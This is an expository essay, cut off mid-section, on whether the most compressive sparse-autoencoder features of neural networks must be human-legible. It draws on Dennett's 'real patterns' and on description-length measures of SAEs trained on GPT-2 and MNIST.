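# Compressibility and human legibility as criteria for features in neural networks

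## Network features, short codes and human labels

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study neural networks by examining the numbers inside them. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every image or token (a word or fragment of a word). Researchers try to break activations into parts, called features, that recur across inputs.

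Researchers judge a decomposition of a network's activations by its economy and its legibility. An economical decomposition describes the activations in few bits, and a legible one has parts that people can name or at least understand. The most widely used method optimizes something close to economy, and its users then look for legibility in the results. They often find it, which raises the question of whether the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits must consist of concepts that people can name.

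### Why single neurons make poor units

A single neuron, one number in the list, is the obvious candidate for a part, but it can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. One neuron in that layer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a label for one would have to list unrelated things.

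The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks that had to encode five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions arranged in a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint trace of others, but rare features are seldom present together, so the overlap causes little error. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so larger spaces have room for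 far more features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neurons can also have mixed meanings for other reasons. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three, including the simple case where the features are perpendicular to one another but are not aligned with the neurons.

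Bricken and colleagues also describe a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and text in which four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each determine the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Measured in bits, these losses are the average lengths of a code for the next token, 1.19 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. The neuron with two meanings therefore gives the shorter code, even without any crowding of features.

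### How a sparse autoencoder works

If neurons are the wrong units, directions may be better. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network used to find these directions by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

The first half, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset to each result and sets every negative result to zero. Each number that comes out is the value of one latent, and a latent is active on an input when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's value by that latent's dictionary vector and adds up the products:

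$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, $f_i(x)$ the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ its dictionary vector (of length one) and $b$ a fixed offset. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary, over a very large number of activations, to reduce

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the values of the active latents. λ sets the trade-off between reducing the error and reducing the penalty.

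A made-up example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the penalty on latent values. Let the activation be (3.1, 7, 3.8), with no offset, and let the dictionary hold five vectors: P = (0.6, 0.8, 0), Q = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the three axis vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Setting the latents for P and Q to 5 gives (3, 4, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (3, 7, 4), with an error of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and a penalty of 10λ. The axis vectors reconstruct the activation exactly, but they use three latents that add up to 13.9, so their penalty is 13.9λ. P and Q have the lower loss at λ = 0.1 (1.05 against 1.39), while the axis vectors have a slightly lower loss at λ = 0.01 (0.139 against 0.15).

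Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per input. Training cannot easily minimize this count because small changes to the weights almost never alter it, so it provides no useful gradient. Researchers penalize the sum of the latents' values instead. Another design, the Top-k SAE, caps the count directly by keeping only the *k* largest values for each input and setting the rest to zero.

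Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by passing it through a layer with fewer numbers than the input has. An SAE may have many more latents than the activation has numbers (Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 vectors for their 512 neurons), but it uses only a few at a time. This design relies on the idea that a body of text involves many concepts, while any one sentence involves very few. Given a list of the active latents and their strengths, someone with the same dictionary can approximate the activation by scaling the corresponding vectors and adding them up. The part of the activation that this sum misses is called dark matter. The list serves as a short code for the activation, and its length in bits depends on the size of the dictionary and the precision of the values. The philosopher Daniel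 Dennett likewise requires a real pattern to have a description shorter than a full listing.

This procedure doesn't take into account whether people can understand the latents. The loss would be exactly the same if P in the example were active on Arabic text and Q on cooking recipes, or if each were active on a jumble that nobody can describe. λ trades accuracy against sparsity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the choice of λ as a balance between accuracy and interpretability, but it is a separate, empirical claim that sparser latents are easier to understand. The link between total information and understanding looks even weaker. Bricken and colleagues first hoped to pick the best dictionary by minimizing the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. They dropped the idea because that total did not generally track how interpretable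 the latents seemed to them. Some runs with hundreds of latents active per token had a lower total than much sparser runs, because they rebuilt the activations more accurately. This evidence comes from one small model and a subjective judgment of interpretability, but it is an early sign that compressibility and human legibility can rank dictionaries differently.

### Where labels come from

The latents in a trained SAE have numbers but no names, so someone has to give each one a label, a short description in ordinary language. The standard procedure is to run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. Dictionaries are now so large that language models do most of the labeling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and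 colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through two open models. For each latent, they showed the language model Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens highlighted, and asked for a concise description.

A label made this way is a guess, so it needs to be tested on passages that were not used to make it. A reader, human or machine, predicts the latent's values from the label alone, and the accuracy of the predictions gives a label score. In simulation, the older version of the test, the reader estimates how strongly the latent responds at every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. Paulo and colleagues added versions that need less computation. In detection, the reader sees a mix of passages and picks out the ones that activate the latent. In fuzzing, the reader sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides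 whether the latent activates on those tokens.

Some labels score very well, such as one for feminine pronouns and nouns, which scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, for various nouns for sports, social groups and objects, scored 0.70 and 0.57, where guessing would score about 0.5. The scores also correlate reasonably well with human ratings of how well labels fit, with rank correlations across 81 labels of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

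The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest responses, they got precise labels that failed on the weaker ones. When they sampled across the whole range, some labels became too vague to be useful. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when one inspects only their strongest responses. Even their featured example, a latent for Arabic script, is less specific when it is weakly active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises to 98% where the latent is strongly active and falls to 25% where it is barely active.

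A latent may score low because it has no simple meaning, because its label is poor, or because the labeler examined the wrong evidence. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it share no simple property. Its detection score was only 0.6, even though its effect on the output is easy to state.

More recent work tries to improve the labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which a language model proposes a label, tests it and revises it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that passages show only what the examples have in common, which may differ from what the latent represents. They trained language models to produce a label directly from a latent's dictionary vector. On their larger set of strictly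 vetted latents, the best model's labels agreed with the existing ones 56% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret as accuracy, because the existing labels came from the procedure they criticize.

Despite these difficulties, the latents are much easier to understand than neurons. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one team member scored both without knowing which was which, on a rubric where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median for latents, scored separately at different strengths of response, was 12. Scores from a single annotator on the research team are weak evidence by themselves, but latents also scored higher when a language model did the scoring. Training that rewarded only reconstruction and sparsity had produced units that a person could mostly interpret.

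### Three grades of legibility

"Legible" covers a range of cases. Some latents match a concept that already has a common name, such as "Arabic script", and the label can use that name.

Other latents have no name but can be described in a sentence. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary letters and digits. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. They saw no pattern in the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that is base64 for six spaces in a row. They then found that it was active on base64 strings that decode into plain text.

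Still other concepts are teachable, meaning that people cannot yet put them into usable words but can learn them through examples or a newly coined word. The best evidence is a chess experiment cited in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). Researchers extracted concepts unfamiliar to human players from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title.

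The line between describable and teachable concepts is not sharp, and it depends largely on how long a description can be. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words might be enough to describe any concept if the description can be long and cumbersome. But they argue that nobody can think or talk efficiently with such descriptions, any more than one could discuss architecture without the word "house". The label scores of Paulo and colleagues don't reflect this problem because they don't account for label length.

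Hewitt and colleagues also warn that familiar names for features can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", which tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The word "sentiment" suggests that the network's concept is the same as the human one, but the two may differ in systematic ways that nobody has looked into.

Each grade of legibility depends on the reader, so calling a latent legible is incomplete without saying to whom. A description of the base64 latent makes sense to a programmer but not to most other people. World champions could grasp the chess concepts, which is why the researchers chose those players. The same holds when the reader is a machine. Paulo and colleagues got lower scores for their labels when a smaller language model made the predictions.

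### What counts as a feature

A latent is a unit of the SAE, and a feature is the pattern in the network that the latent is supposed to pick out, though much of the literature uses "feature" for both. Whether such a pattern has to be understandable to count as a feature depends on how "feature" is defined, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that defining a feature as any function of the input is too permissive. The definition cannot distinguish "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features.

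A feature could instead be defined as a property that humans understand. This definition fits the examples that led researchers to use the word, all of which were strikingly easy to understand. The researchers hesitated to adopt it because of cases like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold discovered a chemical structure that matters for folding, chemists might well not understand it at first, but it would be odd to say that the network had found no feature.

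A feature could also be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because many capable vision models contain curve detectors. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition in mind but declined to commit to it. They admitted that it is slightly circular and noted that it gives little help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition.

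The hesitation matters because the question about short codes stays open only if a feature may be a pattern that nobody understands. If features had to be understandable, they would all be legible by definition, and an efficient unit that nobody could understand would not count as one. Usage has still not settled. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description, and then use "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret. Peng and colleagues call any single number in a representation a feature, and only an "interpretable feature" has to match a concept.

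### Four combinations

Compressibility and legibility can then vary separately. A latent aids compression if adding it to the dictionary shortens the total description of the activations and the dictionary at the same accuracy. It is legible to a given reader if that reader can understand it in one of the three grades.

| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| **Compresses** | The latent for Arabic script | The base64 latent, before anyone worked out what it responds to |
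| **Does not compress** | An entry for "written on a Tuesday", in a network whose activations do not depend on the day | The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean |

The Arabic-script latent is a single number with a two-word name, and it replaces a pattern spread over many neurons, at least 27 of which contribute noticeably. Nobody can summarize the mixed neuron, and describing an activation neuron by neuron doesn't shorten it, because the description is the original list of 512 numbers.

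People can easily write entries like the one for Tuesday on demand. In a concept bottleneck model, which Peng and colleagues contrast with the SAE, the designers choose the concepts before training. Any concept they choose will be legible to them, whether or not it helps shorten a description of the activations.

The base64 latent presumably entered the dictionary because it lowered the training loss, which is a rough guide to whether it shortens the code. It lowered the loss just as well while it still looked like noise to the people studying it. Their discovery changed its place in the table but did not change the parameters of the network or the SAE.

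## Compression as the test of a real pattern

The base64 latent functioned the same way in the sparse autoencoder before and after anyone understood it. This suggests that a latent can pick out something real in a network even if no one can say what it is. The best-known philosophical support for this view comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), an article about whether beliefs exist. Dennett doubted that a belief is a thing in the head like a cell or a virus, but he did not want to dismiss beliefs as fictions, because people predict one another's behavior so well by talking about them. He treated beliefs as patterns in behavior, so he had to explain what makes a pattern real.

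### Six frames of dots

Dennett begins with a simpler case, six frames of 900 dots each, all printed by the same program. In every row of ninety, the program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars. It also flipped some dots at random. Dennett calls the underlying pattern bar code. The frames differ only in the amount of noise. Frame D is almost clean, frames A and C have 25% noise, and nobody could tell frame F from a random scatter.

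Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a receiver. The sender can always transmit the bit map, which gives the color of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For frame D, the sender can instead transmit the rule for the bars and a list of the few dots that break it, which takes far fewer bits. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett defines a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can specify it. A series therefore has a pattern if and only if a more efficient description of it exists.

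Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map", "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description must belong to a general scheme. Sending the single letter F would identify frame F, but a scheme with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots would need names of up to 900 bits.

Dennett gives no figures for the length of these messages, but they are easy to calculate. In an efficient code, an event of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so common events are cheap and rare ones are expensive. If a quarter of the dots break the rule, each of the 675 dots that follow it costs log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and each of the 225 exceptions costs 2 bits. The total is about 730 bits, plus whatever it takes to state the rule. Other noise levels give these costs:

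| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the dots, given the rule | Bits left for stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 827 |
| 1 in 10 | 422 | 478 |
| 1 in 4 | 730 | 170 |
| 1 in 3 | 826 | 74 |
| 1 in 2 | 900 | 0 |

When one dot in three breaks the rule, this code is shorter than the bit map only if the rule fits into 74 bits, about nine characters of ordinary text. Whether it fits depends on the language that sender and receiver share. In a larger frame with the same proportion of noise, the saving would grow while the rule stayed the same length. When half the dots break the rule, knowing the rule doesn't help. Dennett accepts that describing frame F as bar code with exceptions takes, on average, slightly more bits than the bit map.

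The words "whether or not anyone can concoct it" matter even in this simple case. The obvious way to list the exceptions is by position, as Dennett does for frame D. Each position among the 900 dots takes 10 bits, so the list alone is longer than the bit map if more than 90 dots break the rule. For frame A, the list would take about 2,250 bits. Someone who knew only this method would conclude that frame A contains no pattern, although anyone can see the bars and the shorter code exists even if that person never thinks of it.

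### The argument that legibility is irrelevant

In a network, the data are the activations, and the counterpart of the bit map is the full list of numbers in each one. Dennett's criterion then leads to an argument about latents that nobody can name:

1. If a description shorter than the full listing exploits a pattern, that pattern is real.
2. Whether a description is shorter does not depend on whether anyone can understand it.
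3. Some latents shorten the description of the activations although nobody can name what they respond to.
4. Therefore these latents pick out patterns that are as real as the patterns behind named latents.

The first premise applies Dennett's criterion to activations. Dennett mostly has exact copies in mind, while a sparse autoencoder produces approximate ones, but he also allows approximate descriptions. Someone describing frame A might list every exception, say only that it is bar code with 25% noise, or describe just the bars. Leaving out the autoencoder's dark matter is the same kind of choice. Comparing an approximate description with the full listing is then fair only if both are equally accurate, because rounding the numbers would also shorten the listing.

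The second premise looks secure, because a message has the same number of bits whoever reads it. Dennett gives examples of readers who miss patterns that are there. If someone rewrote the 900 bits of frame B as hexadecimal digits, people would struggle to tell the result from random digits. Expert chess players remember positions from real games very accurately but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that humans cannot perceive, and Dennett thinks those patterns would have been there all along.

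The third premise is a factual claim. The base64 latent was an example of it for a time, and some latents may be permanent examples. Dennett's criterion is pass-or-fail, so "as real as" in the conclusion means only that both kinds of latent pass.

Elsewhere in the same article, Dennett ties patterns more closely to observers. He writes that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for recognition, with a "loose but unbreakable link" to observers or perspectives, and he finds the idea of an indiscernible pattern in frame F nearly self-contradictory. Taken strictly, this would mean that nothing is a pattern unless someone could recognize it. But Dennett then defines discernibility in principle in terms of compression, and nothing he writes requires the recognizer to be human. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder, for example, recognizes the pattern behind an unnameable latent every time it activates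 that latent.

Dennett also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. If Jones is wrong a third of the time, correcting his errors over 900 dots takes about 826 bits, compared with about 258 for Brown. Brown's rule and corrections together are shorter than Jones's as long as his rule takes no more than about 570 extra bits to state. A researcher looking for the shortest total description would choose between them on that basis. Dennett instead says that both men can get rich and both patterns are real, and that which one to use depends on how quickly a person can apply it and how much the errors cost. He later goes further and allows that two observers could disagree about which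 parts of the world are pattern and which are noise, with no deeper fact to settle it.

Observers therefore choose among real patterns but do not make them real. The second premise still holds, and legibility is one practical reason to prefer one pattern to another. A researcher who uses a legible but less accurate dictionary is in the same position as Jones.

### Objections to the criterion

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse disputes the first premise in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). He accepts that data are compressible if and only if they exhibit a pattern. But Dennett also regards high-level models, such as an account of someone's beliefs, as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behavior, because they are so much simpler than low-level models. Millhouse argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this view and undermines the usual justification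 for real patterns. For example, a law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature is very short, but nobody can recover the positions of the molecules from it, whereas a compressed file is designed to give back the original.

A latent is closer to the compressed file, because the decoder rebuilds activations from latents. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that an unnameable latent marks a regularity in the activations. It is a stronger objection to any claim about what the network knows or believes, since that would be a high-level model that nobody uses to rebuild anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that compression is not the same as understanding, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original file.

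In another article, which the Santa Fe Institute summarized in 2021, Millhouse proposes his own criterion, that a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that connects the two. Neuroscientists, for example, interpret a brain scanner's measurements by processing them into a map of activity, and the processing can introduce patterns that were not in the brain. Researchers once scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. Under Millhouse's criterion, the longer the program has to be, the less real the pattern is. At the extreme, a lookup table with an entry for every state of a system would allow people to interpret anything as anything, but the table would be enormous.

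A latent that nobody can name does well by Millhouse's criterion, because the program that computes its value is short. In the sparse autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues, this program is a small part of the encoder, with only 512 weights and an offset, and it is just as short for such a latent as for the Arabic-script latent. A familiar label may even require a longer program. If the network's pattern differs from the human concept of sentiment in many cases, a program that translates one into the other has to list those cases. However, the program that computes a latent is just as short when its 512 weights are chosen at random. Millhouse's criterion can help to establish that a network has a given pattern, but something like compression still has to determine which patterns are worth looking for.

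A dictionary may also contain latents that save bits only by repeating what simpler ones already supply. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, deny that such redundant patterns are real. They use Kolmogorov complexity, where K(D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D, and K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that does so given the string P as input. P carries information about D if K(D|P) is smaller than K(D). P need not be enough to reconstruct D, so a pattern can be partial. For example, geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which one two-letter sequence is unusually common, although the locations of these islands are not enough to reconstruct a genome. A single latent is likewise a partial pattern, since it rarely accounts for a whole activation.

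Suñé and Martínez build on the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who added to Dennett's criterion the requirements that a real pattern support projection to unobserved cases and not be redundant. An artificial example shows that Ladyman and Ross's definition still admits redundant patterns. Suppose three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A1, A2 and A3, are joined into one string A, and the data D is two copies of A. D is 1,200 megabytes long but compresses to about 600, because a program can store A once and print it twice. A1 is a genuine pattern in D, and a program that receives it as an input needs only about 400 megabytes of its own. Now suppose Q is A1 followed by 200 megabytes of irrelevant random digits. Receiving Q shortens the program as much as receiving A1. The definition, in the simplified form that Suñé and Martínez give it, would exclude Q only if something simpler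 than Q yielded the whole of D. Q is 400 megabytes long and nothing under about 600 can yield D, so the definition counts Q as a real pattern.

To exclude it, Suñé and Martínez call a pattern Q dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

$$K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) < K(Q).$$

In other words, P is simpler, and Q adds nothing once P is available. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset. A1 correctly makes Q dispensable.

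Neither condition depends on whether people can understand the latent, so a latent that nobody can name is real if no simpler pattern already supplies what it contributes. An illegible latent would fail this test if, for example, it combined Arabic script with extra conditions that carried no information about the activations. It would lose to the latent for Arabic script alone, just as Q loses to A1. A legible latent could also fail if a simpler pattern supplied everything it contributes, even if nobody could name that pattern. Researchers cannot apply this test exactly, because no program can compute K for every string. They can find a simpler substitute for a latent, but they cannot in general prove that none exists.

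Which patterns count as real also depends on the choice of data. Suñé and Martínez admit that anyone can make a random string a real pattern by writing it twice and calling the result a dataset. They restrict their criterion to data that come from the world, but leave open exactly which data qualify. Similarly, a latent in a network could be essential for describing activations on contrived text but useless on any text the network normally processes.

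McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives up the search for a criterion for real patterns. One can write any dataset as the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder, and scientists often extract several patterns from the same measurements. In data on sea-surface height, oceanographers find an ellipsoid, about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles, and explain it by the Earth's rotation. They also find hills and valleys, with the sea some 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and explain these by the uneven distribution of mass inside the Earth. The hills and valleys are part of the noise around the ellipsoid. McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of some structure in the world, because the world caused all the data.

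Against compression in particular, he asks readers to suppose that some structure in the world produces a pattern P, that another pattern Q corresponds to nothing, and that P gives the shortest description of the data. An experimenter could leave that structure alone and change other causes until there was so much noise around P that Q gave the shortest description. The test would then pick out Q, even though the structure behind P had not changed.

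A latent for Arabic script shortens the description of a network's activations only if some of the text it processes is in Arabic. On purely English text, including the latent would make the description longer, even though the network is the same. Compressibility therefore depends on the text as well as the network, and a latent that fails to compress the activations on one body of text may still correspond to something the network can do.

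McAllister's argument is weaker against Dennett than it seems, because Dennett does not require a real pattern to be the shortest description of the data. In the altered experiment, P might still give a shorter description than the bit map, and then both patterns would be real. If the noise hid P completely, as in frame F, Dennett could reply that the data no longer contain P, whatever produced them. McAllister's own conclusion is also hard to accept. A reading of 7 can be written as 100 plus −93, but that does not mean something in the world contributed the 100. If it did, an unnameable latent would be real, but so would every random direction in activation space, and being real would no longer be a reason to study a latent.

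### Real patterns in language models

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use Dennett's idea to explain how grammatical structure can exist in both human minds and neural networks. In their view, the concepts of linguistic theory are real because they explain and predict how people and models use language, even if no particular circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to them.

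In their commentary *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether such patterns belong to the language or to the head. They also ask whether this account is backwards, because in the Game of Life, one of Dennett's examples, a simple rule for switching cells on a grid on and off produces complex patterns of shapes that move and collide, whereas grammar is a tidy theory of something messy. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never had the thought. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, but the concept is still useful for prediction.

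On this view, a grammatical concept can be real without having its own latent, so a short code for the activations need not contain an entry for it. A latent without a name could also be real if it helped to predict something, although the examples Futrell and Mahowald discuss are concepts linguists had already named.

Futrell and Mahowald themselves raise the most serious problem for this program, which is that an overly expressive interpretability model can find structure that is not really there. If the tool that translates activations into grammatical categories is powerful enough, it may work out the categories itself, and its success then tells us little about the network. Millhouse's criterion suggests a partial remedy, which is to count the length of the translating program against the pattern. Futrell and Mahowald put more trust in altering part of a network and observing what changes,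 but they are more skeptical than another commentator, Millière, that such work will cleanly identify the algorithms a network uses.

### The no-miracles argument for features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for realism about features in a different way. Some philosophers of science, following Hilary Putnam, argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this reasoning to the networks themselves, which make accurate predictions about data they have never processed, in tasks from image classification to writing code. They argue that this success would be a miracle if the networks' internal representations did not roughly correspond to things and regularities in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer,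 and those activations are representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match how the network works. They conclude that researchers should be realists about features, understood as the variables in the network's computation.

Activations count as a representation of a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and researchers can make the network misjudge the property by inserting activations from another input. This is a stricter test than compression, since a latent could shorten the description of the activations without affecting the output.

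None of the conditions requires a feature to have a name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat legibility as a separate conjecture, explanatory optimism, which in its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behavior of a suitable class of intelligent systems. They offer no arguments for it. "Alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but which humans fundamentally cannot understand, would count against it. Such a feature would still be real by their argument.

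The argument is weakest where it infers the network's actual features from a successful explanation, because different descriptions can predict the same activations. A complete record of the network's calculations predicts every activation perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record is typically neither concise nor illuminating. Accuracy alone therefore cannot single out one set of features, although they claim that the ideal explanation is unique. Requiring brevity would rule out the complete record, but it might still leave two dictionaries that balance brevity and accuracy differently, like the rules of Jones and Brown. One dictionary might then contain an unnameable latent that has no counterpart in the other.

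The number of wrong explanations researchers might try also matters. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is faithful to the network, and faithful explanations pass the tests 90% of the time while unfaithful ones pass 5% of the time. An explanation that passes then has only about a 15% chance of being faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a probabilistic version of the general argument that avoids this fallacy, but a version for interpretability would need an estimate of how often interpretability explanations succeed. They give one example they consider faithful, an account of how a network does modular arithmetic, and acknowledge that some other explanations do less well when researchers check them layer by layer.

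*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a more modest no-miracles argument for AI systems in general. Its authors had earlier argued that predictive success supports the existence of hidden representations. They now argue only for quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were about something. Their example is the weather-forecasting system GraphCast. They find this version more plausible because it is weaker, and even anti-realists can accept it. It also fits a latent that no one can name, since researchers may be able to show that the latent contributes to a network's predictions long before they can say what, if anything, it is about.

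## Measuring the description length of a decomposition

Dennett's criterion requires counting bits, but SAE research usually reports only L0 and reconstruction error. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) showed how to count the bits by treating an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. Among equally accurate SAEs, they prefer the one that needs the shortest message.

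### Sending activations in two parts

Suppose a sender has to pass a network's activations to a receiver who does not yet have the dictionary. The sender transmits the latent values for each activation and the decoder that turns them back into approximate activations. Statisticians call this a two-part code. Its description length is the number of bits for the latent values plus the number of bits for the decoder. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data it adds almost nothing per activation, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of their calculations.

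Because the receiver gets only approximate activations, sender and receiver have to agree on how much error is acceptable. Without such a tolerance, the shortest message would be an empty one. The tolerance, ε, can limit either the reconstruction error or how much worse the network's predictions become when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The best SAE is then the one with the shortest description length among those whose error stays below ε.

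For each active latent, the sender has to specify which latent it is and how strongly it is active. Picking out one of *D* dictionary entries takes log₂ *D* bits, and the value takes *B* bits, which gives an upper limit on the average message:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The true number of bits can be lower, because a good code gives common latents shorter codewords and because the order in which the sender lists the latents carries no information.

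The formula shows why the sparsest SAE need not have the shortest code. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer latents to be active at the same accuracy, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify. Training for low L0 alone favors ever larger dictionaries, until each activation has its own entry.

### The figures for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 numbers. The SAE has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. They allow 7 bits for each value and compare the SAE with two extremes:

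| Way of describing one activation | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| All 768 numbers | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Dictionary with one entry for every possible input of 128 tokens | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Doubling this SAE's dictionary to 50,000 entries would add one bit for every active latent, so by the formula it would shorten the code only if it also reduced L0 from 65 to 62 or less.

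*Interpretability as Compression* reports 13,993 bits for the dictionary with one entry per input, but its formula gives 2,006. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible inputs of 128 tokens, and identifying one takes 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the value, whereas the published figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7. Replying to a reader under the forum version of the paper, one of the authors confirmed the multiplication and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs. At 2,006 bits, the SAE's code is still shorter, but by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 10.

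Neither figure for this dictionary includes its decoder, which would have more entries than any computer could store. The decoder also matters for a more realistic dictionary with one entry for each of a billion collected activations. Without the decoder, the formula gives 7 + 30 = 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. But the decoder contains a copy of every activation, at 5,376 bits each, and the sender uses each copy only once. That brings the total to about 5,413 bits per token, slightly worse than sending the activations as they are. The SAE's decoder has 19.2 million numbers, which at 8 bits each add only about 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens. So the principle penalizes memorization only if the count includes the decoder.

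The comparison with the raw activation has a different problem, because the SAE recovers 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact apart from rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, but the effect could be large. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code that ignored the latents would need at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, per number to reach the same 93%. This is about 1,473 bits per activation, close to the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's figure is also too high, since leaving out the order of the 65 latents would save about 300 bits. These numbers therefore don't show whether the SAE's code is shorter than a dense description of equal accuracy, or by how much.

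### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities directly on the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To hold accuracy fixed, they compared SAEs that had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the latent values as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per active value. They used how often each latent took each rounded value to calculate the average number of bits an efficient code would need.

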